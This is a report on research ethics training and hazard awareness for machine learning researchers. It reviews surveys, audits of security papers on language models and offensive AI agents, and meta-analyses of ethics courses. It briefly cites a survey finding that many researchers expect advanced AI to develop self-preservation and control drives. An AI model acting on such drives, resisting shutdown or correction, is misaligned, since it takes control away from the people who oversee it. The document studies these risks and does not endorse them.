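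Some of this unfamiliarity is ordinary specialisation. In the same survey, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation and 41% of Markov random fields, both standard topics in machine learning. People can also hold an idea without knowing its name. About half the participants (51%) agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI. This is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, but fewer participants knew even a little about that term.

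A vocabulary test is a poor substitute for a test of understanding, because Mara could define all four terms and still not think of what a scammer could do with a ten-second recording. It also only suits a programme that covers the hazards those terms describe.

### Familiarity and concern are only weakly related

Field also asked participants how much they agreed with nine statements about AI, most of them about risk. People who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23) or that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly (−0.30). A correlation of −0.30 means that familiarity accounts for about 9% of the variation in answers, so Field overstates the link by calling it strong. Familiarity was almost unrelated (0.09) to agreement that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic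 risks.

Most participants (77%) agreed with that last statement, although 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both. They may believe that researchers should pay attention to a risk even when public discussion exaggerates it.

One explanation for the correlations is that learning about AI safety makes people more concerned. Field leans towards this explanation and suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If he is right, a course on the concepts should raise concern. The other explanation is that people who are already worried read about the subject. In that case, a course for unworried researchers might inform them without making them more concerned.

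The make-up of the sample could also produce a correlation. About one participant in ten worked on AI safety, and Field recruited most of them through a fellowship in the subject. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers averaged 1.57 for agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics. Safety researchers tend both to know the terms and to take the risk seriously. Such a small group can create much of a weak correlation, even if knowledge and concern are unrelated among everyone else. Recalculating the correlation without them would be a simple first check.

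Surveying the same people twice, perhaps a year apart, would help separate the two explanations. If learning drives concern, among people who start out equally concerned, those who know more should become more concerned over the year. If concern drives learning, the people who start out more concerned should learn more. A new job or new colleagues could still change both knowledge and concern.

An experiment would give a clearer answer. An organisation could randomly assign half of its researchers to take a course now and the rest to take it later, then measure everyone's knowledge and concern before the second group starts. It would need to measure both, because unchanged concern would be little evidence about the effect of learning if the course taught people nothing. If knowledge rose but concern stayed the same, the first explanation would look much weaker, at least for that course.

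Field ran a small experiment in which he randomly assigned each participant one of four readings, each taking less than five minutes. Three were warnings about advanced technology, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article about blocking malicious uses of AI. Participants rated the nine statements before and after reading. Their ratings shifted slightly towards concern, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

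This counts against the idea that a short, vivid text will change experts' minds. It does not settle whether learning raises concern, because five minutes is too short to learn a field. Only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, or about 22 per reading if they were evenly spread, and a comparison of groups that small can easily miss a modest effect. Concern is also an attitude, so even a large shift would not show what people did afterwards.

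### In published papers, naming a danger seldom leads to a safeguard

Published papers can help check what researchers say about themselves. In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) examined 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on attacking or defending language models. They looked for an ethics section, then read the parts where authors usually reflect on their work, and finally searched the whole text for words such as "ethics". They found no discussion of ethics in 41 of the 80 papers, and only 37% mentioned misuse.

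None of the 80 papers reported that its authors had warned a model's maker about a weakness before publishing it, although such warnings are normal practice in computer security. Some researchers had little reason to give a warning, because they attacked models they had trained themselves or older ones that were no longer the best available. But others tested newer commercial models. The researchers also disagreed about whether their work carried any risk. Some who proposed defences described them as impossible to misuse, while another team warned that attackers could study its defence to get round it.

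A more recent audit, *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025, revised 2026), examined 54 papers on AI agents that attack computer systems to test their security. Of these, 31 (57%) acknowledged that others could misuse the work, but only 8 (15%) reported a concrete countermeasure, such as restricting access to the agent or giving defenders specific advice against attacks by AI.

Among the 31 papers that recognised the danger, 23% reported a concrete countermeasure, compared with 4% of the rest. With so few papers, that difference could be due to chance. The difference was clearer when Happe and Cito also counted general security advice, with figures of 52% and 9%. Authors took more care over their own experiments than over what others might do with the results. In 91% of papers, they described some protection against accidents during testing, such as running the agent in an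 isolated environment.

Papers that mentioned dual use were also more likely to publish their code or the instructions given to the agent. Of the 27 papers that published either, 70% mentioned dual use, compared with 44% of those that published neither. Publishing may itself prompt authors to add a warning, but an evaluator who counted warnings would still rate the more open group as more careful.

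The two audits score withholding code in opposite ways. Lent and colleagues treat missing code as a shortcoming because defenders need it to test their own systems, while Happe and Cito count withholding it for security reasons as a safeguard. Both positions are reasonable, so a programme that plans to count restricted releases should first decide which kinds of work it wants researchers to restrict.

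Like Barnett's count of audio papers, these audits cover only what authors published. Happe and Cito therefore treat a missing safeguard as a gap in reporting and do not accuse researchers of misconduct.

### Recent surveys mostly ask about AI in general

The largest of the four surveys, by O'Donovan and colleagues, is also the most recent to ask ordinary researchers about misuse, though its answers date from the summer of 2024. Of the 3,718 people who said what worried them most, 10.6% named malicious use, 9.9% named incorrect or inappropriate use and 8.8% named misinformation. Only 3% named existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival). Most respondents were optimistic overall, and 87% thought the benefits of AI at least balanced the risks.

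The same researchers looked more worried when they could choose as many harms as they liked from a list. According to Tech Brew (2025), 77% chose misinformation and 59% chose an increase in cybercrime. Much of the gap arises because the open question allowed only one worry, but a list also reminds people of harms they might not have thought of. Surveys meant to measure what researchers notice unaided should therefore ask the open question first.

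Surveys that ask for forecasts give a different impression. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 round of a series in which published authors estimate when AI will reach certain abilities and how good or bad the results will be. According to Field, roughly 40% of respondents in an earlier round gave catastrophic outcomes a chance of more than 10%. O'Donovan and colleagues object that such questions treat researchers as forecasters and hide their uncertainty. Both sets of results can be right, because someone might put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still name fraud as their main worry.

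In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study from late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They judged that, if things carry on as usual, 18 of the risks each have a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as over a million deaths. They gave the most responsibility for dealing with the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. These experts were invited, and their views may not be typical of the field. A researcher in a small university group who shared their views could easily conclude that others were responsible for dealing with misuse.

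None of these newer surveys measured what researchers do about misuse in their own projects. The best figure for that still comes from 48 language researchers in 2022, before AI agents wrote much code. An organisation that wants a baseline for its own researchers will have to measure it.

### Ask four things before the programme starts

A short questionnaire can cover what researchers know, whether they recognise a hazard in a concrete case, what they have done before and whether they feel allowed to act. It should go out before anyone announces the course, because the announcement alone may prompt them to think about misuse.

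Knowledge questions should cover what the job requires. For Mara's group, that might mean naming two ways criminals have used cloned voices, describing a way to release a model in stages, and saying who can review one. Asking people to explain something is better than asking how familiar they are with it, since people can misjudge their own knowledge.

Evaluators can test recognition by giving people a one-page description of a project and asking what they would do before releasing it, without mentioning ethics or misuse. They can then ask directly how somebody could misuse it. The open question should come first because the direct one prompts people to look for misuse. In workshops described in *REFLECTing SPERET* (2025), researchers who study eye movements could name several misuses of their work when prompted, though some who did basic research saw their work as neutral. People who find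 the hazard only after the direct question already have the knowledge but need a reminder at the right moment. The test should also include a harmless project, or people who report a hazard in every project will get the best scores.

As Greene and colleagues suggest, questions about past actions could cover recent work, such as the last three papers, models or datasets each person released. The organisation could ask whether anyone raised possible misuse, at what stage, and whether anything changed as a result. It can check some of the answers against emails and release records. The wording needs a trial run. When Kaffee and colleagues asked at which stages of a project people considered misuse, 58% ticked "At none of these stages" and also ticked some stages.

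Permission is the easiest of the four to overlook. Evaluators can ask researchers whom they would contact if they wanted to delay a release by two weeks, whether they expect that person to agree, and what they think they would lose by asking. They can then ask the heads of the researchers' groups whether a junior member may request a delay. If the heads say yes and the students say no, someone needs to tell the students that they may ask. If both say no, the organisation should change the rule before it pays for a course.

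## Choose a course design from the meta-analyses of ethics training

If a baseline survey shows that researchers need a course, the best-supported design gives them realistic cases and has them work out what they would do. The evidence on other choices, such as course length or whether to make the course compulsory, is weaker and sometimes contradictory. Nearly all the evidence comes from courses for students and scientists in other fields, and from tests given during or soon after class.

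### How a meta-analysis pools studies

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one average. The reviewers decide which studies qualify, convert each result into an effect size, and give more weight to the more precise results, which usually come from larger studies. They measure precision by the variance, v, which is how much a result would vary by chance across repeats of the study with new participants.

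Ethics courses differ too much to share a single true effect. Reviewers therefore usually estimate how much the true effects vary from course to course, call this τ² (tau squared), and include it in each study's weight, w:

average effect = sum of (w × g) ÷ sum of w, where w = 1 ÷ (v + τ²)

For example, three hypothetical courses might have effects of 0.20, 0.60 and 1.00, with variances of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.09. If τ² were zero, the average would be 0.34, because the most precise study would get nearly three quarters of the weight. A standard method gives a τ² of about 0.11 for these numbers, which raises the average to 0.53. The higher figure better describes a varied set of courses, but it depends more on small studies, which are the most likely to go unpublished when their results are disappointing.

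To find moderators, reviewers can compare the average effects of courses with and without a given feature. They can also use meta-regression, which estimates the influence of several features at once, so that an effect of course length, for instance, isn't mistaken for an effect of role play. Neither method is as good as an experiment, because the teachers chose their own designs, and courses with role play may also have had better teachers.

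### Three reviews found similar averages

Antes and colleagues (2009) pooled 26 evaluations of ethics courses for scientists and found a modest average effect before correction (d = 0.37). Watts and colleagues (2017) covered 66 studies with 10,069 participants and found an average d of 0.48. *Effective Strategies for Research Integrity Training* (Katsarov, Andorno and colleagues, 2022) found an average g of 0.52 across 30 studies, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 0.43 to 0.61.

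The reviews covered different kinds of courses, so the rise from 0.37 to 0.52 doesn't by itself mean that courses have improved. Watts and colleagues included ethics teaching across the sciences, including some courses for nurses that had nothing to do with research. Katsarov and colleagues included only research ethics training and left out courses that only taught people to avoid plagiarism. Of the 66 studies in the 2017 review, 13 met Katsarov and colleagues' criteria. This limited overlap makes the similar averages a little more reassuring, although Shane Connelly and Michael Mumford helped write both the 2009 and the 2017 reviews.

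An overall average mixes tests of memory with tests of judgement, so the results for separate outcomes are more useful.

| Review | Outcome | Average effect | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watts and colleagues | Knowledge | 0.78 | 27 |
| Watts and colleagues | Moral reasoning | 0.39 | 47 |
| Watts and colleagues | Moral judgement | 0.25 | 13 |
| Katsarov and colleagues | Knowledge | 0.64 | 28 |
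| Katsarov and colleagues | Judgement | 0.41 | 23 |
| Katsarov and colleagues | Sensitivity (noticing an ethical problem) | 0.42 | 13 |
| Katsarov and colleagues | Attitude | 0.46 | 6 |
| Katsarov and colleagues | "Behaviour" | 0.69 | 5 |

Both reviews found larger gains in knowledge than in judgement, as you would expect from how the two are tested. In one knowledge question that Katsarov and colleagues describe, people pick which of several activities does not count as a contribution to a paper. In tests of judgement, people have to justify a decision, a skill that takes longer to develop. Sensitivity is probably the most relevant of these outcomes for hazard awareness training, though a test of it usually gives people a cue that Mara wouldn't have at work.

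The figure for behaviour is the least secure, because it comes from 5 effects and 121 people and its confidence interval runs from 0.36 to 1.03. The label is also misleading, because Katsarov and colleagues counted planned as well as actual behaviour, along with moral courage and self-efficacy (people's confidence that they can act). Those outcomes range from attitudes (level 2a) through intentions (3a) to actual practice (3b). One of the behavioural measures was whether people answered a questionnaire carelessly, which the reviewers took as a sign that they did not value science. Mara could gain confidence, plan to ask for a review and answer the questionnaire carefully, and still post the weights on Friday.

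No newer meta-analysis of research ethics training seems to have appeared by late 2026. More recent reviews describe and sort studies without pooling their effects. In health care, *Bioethical knowledge in students and health professionals* found 16 articles that tested bioethics training. Most reported gains, and the courses varied widely in length and format. Closer to machine learning, *Ethics in AI Engineering Education* (2026) covers 25 studies, from 2021 to May 2025, that taught AI ethics to students in higher education. But *AI ethics education* (2025) found that many such courses don't use well-supported methods of assessing students, which makes it hard to tell whether they have learned anything. Anyone designing a course for machine learning researchers therefore has to borrow from research ethics training.

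### The true effects are probably smaller

In the review by Watts and colleagues, published studies had an average effect of 0.59 and unpublished ones 0.25. Courses in published studies may be better than the rest. Authors and editors may also be less interested in courses that didn't work, which would make the published average too high.

Katsarov and colleagues found no such gap, with average effects of 0.55 for peer-reviewed work and 0.50 for unpublished work. However, they had only 13 unpublished effects, and their data are still barely consistent with a true gap of about 0.3. They also found signs that three studies of judgement were missing. Adding estimates for these lowered the average effect on judgement from 0.41 to 0.33.

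Published studies can also omit results. One evaluation reviewed by Katsarov and colleagues used two tests of judgement, but gave no figures for the Defining Issues Test because it had shown no significant effect. This established questionnaire scores how far people reason from moral principles instead of self-interest or convention. Katsarov and colleagues could count only the other test, so the study looked more successful than it was. None of the studies they included found a significant gain on the Defining Issues Test.

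Many of the tests are weak. Van Loon, Crean and colleagues (2026), in *How is the Impact of Responsible Conduct of Research Education Evaluated?*, examined 162 articles and found that 112 (69%) used measures that nobody had described as validated, meaning checked to see that they measure what they are supposed to. They found 15 measures about research practice with at least some evidence of reliability or validity, and rated that evidence as strong for only three. None of the 15 had evidence that people who learned nothing between two tests would get the same score on both, which makes before-and-after comparisons hard to interpret.

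Teachers who write their own test may also fit it to what they taught. Katsarov and colleagues report that Watts and colleagues found smaller effects on ready-made measures than on measures designed for research ethics courses. A ready-made test can miss what a course was about, so this difference doesn't prove that the custom tests were too easy. Crean and colleagues, for example, cite the objection that the Defining Issues Test is a strange way to assess a course on knowledge and rules.

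Hazard awareness training needs a custom test, because none of the 15 measures that van Loon and colleagues analysed covers the use of AI in research or ethical concerns about new technology. The closest item is a question, in one knowledge test, about a scientist who discovers that a finding could have serious unintended consequences.

Study design also affects the reported gains. Katsarov and colleagues found that studies without a control group may overestimate gains, especially in knowledge. Studies in which at least half the participants responded reported effects about 0.26 to 0.29 smaller than those with a low or undisclosed response rate, perhaps because people who got little from a course don't respond. But studies that accounted for people's wish to give respectable answers reported larger effects, so not every weakness inflates the results.

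Watts and colleagues found a negligible loss of learning by a later test, but they had only 8 follow-up effects. Median scores in the Azerbaijan biosafety courses dropped between one year's course and the next, which is a reason to doubt that finding. *Effects of a Novel Responsible Conduct of Research Training Program*, a study of doctoral students in biology and biomedicine, starts from the premise that little is known about long-term effectiveness.

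A sensible plan would assume an effect on judgement nearer 0.25 than 0.5, because Watts and colleagues found an average of 0.25 both for moral judgement and for unpublished studies. An organisation that needs a bigger change should not rely on a course alone.

### Make participants decide what they would do

Katsarov and colleagues divided courses into three types. Theoretical courses don't involve learners in practical ethical problems. Deliberative courses have learners discuss concrete problems, but only practical courses include the psychological and emotional side of dealing with those problems. The table gives the average effect for each type, with the number of effects in brackets.

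| Type of course | Knowledge | Judgement | Attitude, sensitivity and "behaviour" combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | 0.53 (8) | Too few to report | 0.30 (8) |
| Deliberative | 0.48 (12) | 0.13 (12) | 0.49 (11) |
| Practical | 1.01 (8) | 0.63 (11) | 0.69 (5) |

In a deliberative version of Mara's case, participants would discuss whether it is right to release a voice model that scammers could use. In a practical version, one participant would play Mara, hear that a doctoral student needs the release for a job application, and have to say something to the head of the group. Discussing cases is still the usual recommendation, and half of the 99 research integrity teachers in a European survey that Katsarov and colleagues cite thought it was the best approach. But the average effect of deliberative courses on judgement was so small that it could be due to chance.

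In their 2009 review, Antes and colleagues also found that the more successful courses were interactive, used cases, and let participants practise making realistic decisions. The particular method may matter less, since practical courses in the 2022 review included role play, personal coaching and an interactive novel.

The meta-regressions behind some of these conclusions warrant caution. Katsarov and colleagues tried hundreds of models and kept the best. Their model for knowledge uses eight predictors to explain 28 effects and accounts for all of the variation between studies. The model is more likely to have fitted chance patterns in the data than to have captured everything that makes a course work. The researchers also couldn't test whether teachers' skill mattered, because few studies described the teachers.

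Their finding that practical courses have an advantage is better supported than their other findings. It appears in both the simple averages and the regressions, and it held when they left out various individual studies. They had also registered the prediction (for outcomes other than knowledge) before they coded the studies.

Watts and colleagues found weaker effects for courses that used emotional cases, which seems to contradict this. But both reviews may be right, because reading an emotional case is different from doing an emotionally involving exercise. In a case, the learner only reads about what upsetting things happen to the victims, while practical courses deal with the learner's own motives and feelings, such as the fear of annoying a supervisor. A distressing story could distract people from the decision, but their own reluctance to speak up is part of it. According to Katsarov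 and colleagues, some of the strongest effects in the 2017 review came from courses that taught people to analyse emotions, forecast what might happen and think through consequences.

That reading is plausible, but confirming it would take an experiment that varies whether the same case is distressing or plain and whether it includes a personal decision. Until someone runs one, a course on voice cloning can leave out a recording of a sobbing victim, but it should include the awkwardness of asking for a delay after the head of the group has announced the date.

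Courses that covered laboratory safety were among the weakest in the 2017 review, with an average of 0.19. This is worrying for hazard awareness training, because laboratory safety is the closest familiar subject. The reason isn't clear. Safety lessons may consist mostly of rules, or the tests may have covered ethical matters that had little to do with safety. The result is a reason not to model the course on a safety briefing, though it doesn't show that people can't learn about hazards.

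Earlier reviews found that repeated practice helps, especially when people do the exercises alone, but Katsarov and colleagues found no significant advantage in covering more cases. Courses with eight or more cases had an average effect on judgement of 0.33, compared with 0.49 for those with five to seven. Katsarov and colleagues suggest that courses with very many cases may have covered them superficially. In a half-day course, it is probably better to work through one case thoroughly and then have people apply the same steps to a project of their own.

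### Teach the rules after the case

Courses in which learners applied a code or guideline had an average effect on knowledge of 0.81, compared with 0.43 for courses that mentioned one only superficially. A course for people who have to know the rules should therefore have them practise applying those rules.

For other outcomes, Katsarov and colleagues conclude that courses without guidelines tended to do better. They suggest that people may resist a judgement they haven't reached themselves, and may think less hard about a problem if they have already been given the solution. The evidence for this conclusion is thin, however. Courses without guidelines had a very high average effect on judgement (1.08), but that average came from only three effects, and guidelines made no significant difference in the regression for judgement. For attitude, sensitivity and "behaviour" combined, courses that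 applied guidelines had a higher average (0.64) than those with none (0.47). The conclusion depends mainly on a regression that combined all the outcomes.

An earlier review, by Torrence and colleagues, found that effective courses do introduce and explain the rules. A reasonable compromise is to let participants struggle with a case first and then apply the organisation's rules to it. Katsarov and colleagues suggest having learners apply guidelines to complex cases that call for judgement, but they had no direct comparison between starting with the case and starting with the rules.

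### Choose the format and length

Short courses can work, but very short ones seem to work less well. Watts and colleagues found a larger average effect for courses under 8 hours (0.61) than for those of 16 hours or more (0.39). Katsarov and colleagues suspected that this was because short courses often teach and test knowledge, which is easier to improve. When they looked at knowledge and judgement separately, length made no significant difference. Across all outcomes, however, courses of five hours or more did better than shorter ones by about 0.3 to 0.4, after allowing for other features. Going beyond ten hours showed no sign of further benefit.

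A half-day session falls into the under-five-hours group, but research on business ethics gives some support for the workshop format. *A meta-analytic investigation of business ethics instruction* (Waples, Antes and colleagues, 2009) found that 25 programmes had minimal impact overall, but a later meta-analysis, *What is working, what is not, and what we need to know*, found that professional, focused programmes run as workshops did especially well. A workshop for working researchers fits that description, although its participants will face different decisions from those of business students and managers. The simplest precaution is to add some preparation and a follow-up meeting, which would bring the total above five hours.

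Compulsory courses produced smaller gains in knowledge than voluntary ones, by about 0.31 in the regression, perhaps because volunteers are likely to be more interested. For attitude, sensitivity and "behaviour" combined, the average was higher for compulsory courses (0.59) than for voluntary ones run within an institution (0.39), though that comparison didn't adjust for other differences. The evidence doesn't settle which is better, but a voluntary session will miss people who see no hazard in their work, some of whom may need it most. It makes sense to require the course for everyone who can release a model or dataset, and to hold it in working hours.

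Katsarov and colleagues found no significant difference between online, in-person and mixed courses. Earlier reviews had favoured a mixture, but only three of the effects on knowledge in the 2022 review came from mixed courses, too few to show much. Individual learning, much of which people can do online, had an advantage of 0.55 for knowledge over a combination of individual and group work. For attitude, sensitivity and "behaviour", the combination had the highest average (0.68), compared with 0.36 for individual work and 0.40 for group work. Participants can therefore learn the facts alone and spend their time together on practice.

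Antes and colleagues found that separate seminars did better than ethics lessons within an existing course, and the 2017 review found the same. Separate courses may have done better because they had room for more topics. One direct comparison found no advantage for separate courses. Both formats improved moral courage and the ability to see other people's perspectives, but neither improved judgement or knowledge of research rules. Even so, a separate session is easier for an organisation with no ethics teaching to build on, and it can still use cases from the participants' daily work.

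The reviews also disagree about whether people from different fields should train together. Earlier reviews found that courses worked less well for mixed groups, and one made it a golden rule to avoid them. Katsarov and colleagues found no such disadvantage once they allowed for other features. A speech group and an image group could share a session as long as each has a case it finds believable.

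More activities don't obviously make a course better. In the regressions, effects fell as the number of teaching methods rose. The simple averages for judgement are erratic, though, at 0.74 for courses with one to three methods, 0.07 for four to six and 0.60 for seven to nine. These results are a reason to question each added activity, but hardly a reason to drop an exercise that has a clear purpose.

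### An outline for a half-day session

The session below is for about 12 machine learning researchers and targets one behaviour, asking for a review before release. It takes just over five hours, including 40 minutes of preparation and a 50-minute follow-up but not the break. Nobody has tested this combination. The evidence column gives findings from the meta-analyses, and the last column lists the design's further assumptions.

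| Time | What participants do | Evidence | What is extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beforehand, 40 minutes | Alone and online, study known misuses of voice cloning and answer questions about them | Individual learning went with larger gains in knowledge | That facts about misuse work like facts about research rules |
| 25 minutes | Read a project description that does not mention misuse, and write down what they would do before releasing the results | None directly | That practice without a cue helps people notice hazards at work |
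| 60 minutes | Play out Mara's release in small groups, then swap roles and repeat it | Practical courses had the largest effects, and courses with role play had an average effect on judgement of 0.62 | That the advantage carries over from disputes about data and authorship to decisions about misuse |
| 30 minutes | Apply the organisation's release rules to the same case | Applying guidelines went with larger gains in knowledge | That rules do less harm to independent judgement if they come after the case |
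| 20 minutes | Take a break | | |
| 50 minutes | List possible misuses of something they plan to release, first alone and then with a partner | Mixing individual and group work went with larger effects on attitude and sensitivity | That people can assess their own projects as fairly as an invented one |
| 40 minutes | Draft a request for review and make it aloud to someone playing the head of the group | Practical courses had the largest effects | That rehearsing a request makes a real one more likely |
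| 15 minutes | Send a real request, or write down why the project doesn't need one | None directly | That a first request makes later ones easier |
| A month later, 50 minutes | Report what happened, then assess a new project without a cue | Courses of five hours or more did better overall | That time counts in the same way when it is spread out |

The role play needs at least three parts: Mara, the doctoral student and the head of the group. Each player gets a card with facts the others don't have. Mara might learn from hers that the model can copy a voice from ten seconds of audio, and the head might learn that a rival laboratory is about to publish. The head should have good reasons to go ahead, or the exercise will be too easy. Swapping roles lets senior people feel what it is like to ask for a delay and junior people see that a head who hesitates isn't necessarily indifferent.

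The case should have several defensible answers, such as a staged release, an added safeguard, or a full release after review. If the only acceptable answer is to withhold the model, participants will learn to guess what the facilitator wants. For the same reason, one of the two projects that participants assess without a cue should be harmless, and half the participants should see it first.

In a group where AI agents write most of the code, the story can begin when an agent has prepared the upload and asks Mara to approve it. The participant playing Mara should have to work out what to ask before approving it.

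The facilitator should know the field well enough to answer technical objections. Antes and colleagues found larger effects when the people who wrote up the evaluation had also taught the course. Their expertise may explain this, but so may their enthusiasm or their interest in a good result, so an organisation that hands the session to somebody else shouldn't expect the same effect. A researcher from another group, with a day to prepare, is probably a better choice than an ethics specialist who has never released a model.

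If only two hours are available, organisers should keep the role play and the real request for review. Participants can read the rules beforehand, though they may then think less hard about the case, and can list the misuses of their own project at their desks. The request takes 15 minutes and is the only part of the morning in which participants actually do what the course is meant to get them to do, but organisers will be most tempted to cut it because it looks like administration.

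## Check whether learning reaches conduct

Few studies have checked whether scientists behave differently after an ethics course. Almost all the controlled studies that did were about plagiarism, mostly by students. Outside research, safety training seems to change how workers behave, but phishing training barely changed the behavior of almost 20,000 staff at a health system. Behavior looks harder to change in machine learning research than in either of those settings.

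### Controlled studies of conduct are nearly all about plagiarism

Marusic and colleagues' Cochrane review included only studies with a comparison group. They found 31, published between 1990 and 2014, with 9,571 participants in total. Fifteen assigned people at random. Twenty-one dealt with plagiarism and ten with research integrity or ethics, and most participants were undergraduates.

Sixteen of the studies measured actual conduct (level 3b). Fourteen of these concerned plagiarism, and the other two compared versions of the form journal authors use to declare who did what. So no study in the review tested whether a course changed any conduct other than plagiarism, and none tested a way to reduce fabrication (making up data) or falsification (altering data).

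Serious misconduct is hard to study partly because few people admit to it. *NSF Fellows’ perceptions about incentives, research misconduct, and scientific integrity* cites an analysis of 42 surveys in which 2.9% of respondents admitted to it. A trial would need about 1,600 people in each group, all answering honestly, to have an 80% chance of detecting a course that halved that rate.

In Retraction Watch's interview *Do interventions to reduce misconduct actually work?*, two of the Cochrane reviewers, Elizabeth Wager and Ana Marusic, gave two reasons why plagiarism might respond better to training. First, its definition is technical, so some students don't know that citing a source doesn't entitle them to copy large parts of it. Second, software can measure how much text a student has copied, which makes small changes visible. Requests for review can also be measured, but training would fill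 a similar gap in knowledge only where researchers don't know that they can ask.

The reviewers counted nine studies in which active training reduced plagiarism, four in which it did not and one with mixed effects. Practical exercises seemed to help. In one randomised trial, undergraduates heard a 30-minute presentation on plagiarism, and some also did homework on recognising it. Those who did the homework averaged 2.57 citation problems in their term papers, compared with 3.87 for the others, but scored no higher on a test of knowledge about plagiarism.

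A smaller classroom study found the reverse. Students spotted more plagiarised sentences in test examples after the training, but the improvement in their own paraphrasing could have been due to chance. An evaluator who relies on a knowledge test can therefore overestimate or underestimate how much behaviour has changed.

Checking for misconduct may matter more than teaching people the rules in some settings. In a Croatian study of medical students, the median essay contained 17% plagiarised text when students received no warning, 21% when teachers told them plagiarism was forbidden, and 2% when teachers said that software would check the essays and plagiarism would be penalised. The study compared different groups of students over time, so something else may also have changed. A randomised trial elsewhere found that a warning about such software made no difference, with 7.6% overlapping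 text among students who received it and 7.3% among those who didn't.

The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as very low for several reasons. Most of the studies were small, measured effects straight after training and used unvalidated tests. Only three of the 15 randomised studies described a sound way of randomising people. Many studies also gave too little detail about the course for anyone to repeat it.

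The review by Marusic and colleagues is probably too pessimistic about knowledge. It describes the effects of integrity training on knowledge as minimal or short-lived, based on three studies. Two of those reported gains of 0.44 and 0.75 standard deviations. The third compared an online course with a classroom course for researchers in India. After three months the classroom group's small lead had disappeared, but median scores in both groups were still well above where they had started (up from 62% to 80% online, and from 69% to 83% in the classroom). These findings agree with the pooled results for knowledge in later reviews.

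### Why the Cochrane reviewers did not calculate an average

Marusic and colleagues planned to pool the studies they reviewed, as other reviewers of ethics training did, but gave up because the courses, participants and outcomes differed too much.

Two of the review's plagiarism trials show the problem with averaging effects. The homework trial had an effect of about 1.1 standard deviations on citation problems. In another trial, 12.2% of the text in students' assignments matched other sources after they took an online-style module on academic integrity, compared with 14.8% for students who had no instruction. That effect is about 0.17 standard deviations and could easily be due to chance. The simple average of the two effects is about 0.6, which doesn't describe the effect of either course. Both trials at least dealt with plagiarism, whereas other studies in the review measured moral reasoning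 or attitudes towards research on seriously ill people. Converting all these results into standard deviations puts them on one scale, but the studies still measured different things.

The Cochrane reviewers counted 20 studies in Antes and colleagues' 2009 meta-analysis, and only one of them met the Cochrane criteria.

Pooling results lets someone choosing between role play and a lecture compare many courses, even if the average is rough. But telling a board that a course will lead to more careful releases requires evidence about releases, or at least about similar decisions.

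### Surveys link training to both better and worse behaviour

A cheaper approach is to ask working scientists what training they have had and how they have behaved. Anderson, Horn and colleagues (2007), in *What do mentoring and training in the responsible conduct of research*, reported on eight categories of problematic behaviour, using a 2002 survey of researchers funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Replies came from 1,479 early-career scientists (a 43% response rate) and 1,768 mid-career scientists (52%).

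Early-career scientists who had ethics training were more likely to report problems in how they handled data. Mid-career scientists who had been taught ethics both in separate courses and within other courses reported fewer problems with following policies, using funds and cutting corners.

LabOnline's *Lecturing on ethics leads to misconduct* (2007) reported these results under a headline that the survey can't support. The article suggests that ethics lessons may give people pointers on how to manipulate data. But trained scientists may recognise more of their own behaviour as a problem, and so report more of it. Institutions with known problems may also send more of their staff on courses. Some associations would probably appear by chance, given eight categories, two career stages and several kinds of training and mentoring. Melissa Anderson, who led the research, told LabOnline that ethics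 training is useful but needs better teaching.

The results for mentoring are more suggestive. Early-career scientists were less likely to report problematic behaviour of their own if their mentors had advised them on ethics, research or personal matters, and more likely to if the advice was on finances and professional survival. Scientists under pressure may seek out advice on survival, so the advice need not be the cause. Still, a half-day course may have little effect on Mara if the head of her group tells her every week that careers depend on releasing first.

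Hailu, Wolde and colleagues (2025) surveyed 244 health researchers in Ethiopia, 82% of those they approached, for *Magnitude and Factors Associated with Research Misconduct at a Public University*. The survey doesn't settle whether learning changes conduct.

| Self-reported at least once | With ethics training (161 people) | Without (83 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Getting round research ethics rules | 27.3% | 32.5% |
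| Plagiarism | 24.2% | 31.3% |
| Fabrication or falsification | 39.1% | 43.4% |
| Authorship misconduct | 47.8% | 47.0% |
| Conflict of interest | 20.5% | 34.9% |

Only the difference for conflict of interest was statistically significant. If training had no effect, five independent comparisons would still produce at least one such result about 23% of the time. Hailu and colleagues also report an overall misconduct rate of 37.3% with training and 38.6% without. This can't be the share of people who reported at least one form of misconduct, as they describe it, because 47.5% of participants reported authorship misconduct alone. The separate categories are therefore safer to use.

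These surveys can't show what training caused, because people and institutions chose who received it. They also depend on people admitting to misconduct, and a course might make them more or less willing to do that.

### Some training may do harm

Marusic and colleagues noted that no study reported adverse effects. This is weak evidence that there were none, because they hadn't expected harm and didn't assess it. Other researchers have found possible harm when they looked for it.

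Antes, Wang and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluating the effects that existing instruction on responsible conduct of research*, tested 173 people who took ordinary research ethics courses at American universities and medical schools. The courses did not make participants' decisions about written problems more ethical, and their decisions about business matters, such as bidding for contracts, got worse. Participants became better at noticing what was going on in a situation and considering their own motives, but less inclined to seek help or consider other people's perspectives. They also became more inclined to endorse deception, retaliation and avoiding responsibility.

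These are answers on a test (level 2b), so they don't show that anyone later deceived a colleague. The decline in seeking help is still a warning for a programme that mainly aims to get people to ask for a review. Antes and colleagues suggest that courses may make people overconfident in their ability to handle problems, or too concerned with avoiding them. Only about a fifth of the instructors they contacted enrolled their courses. If those were the more confident teachers, typical courses may do no better.

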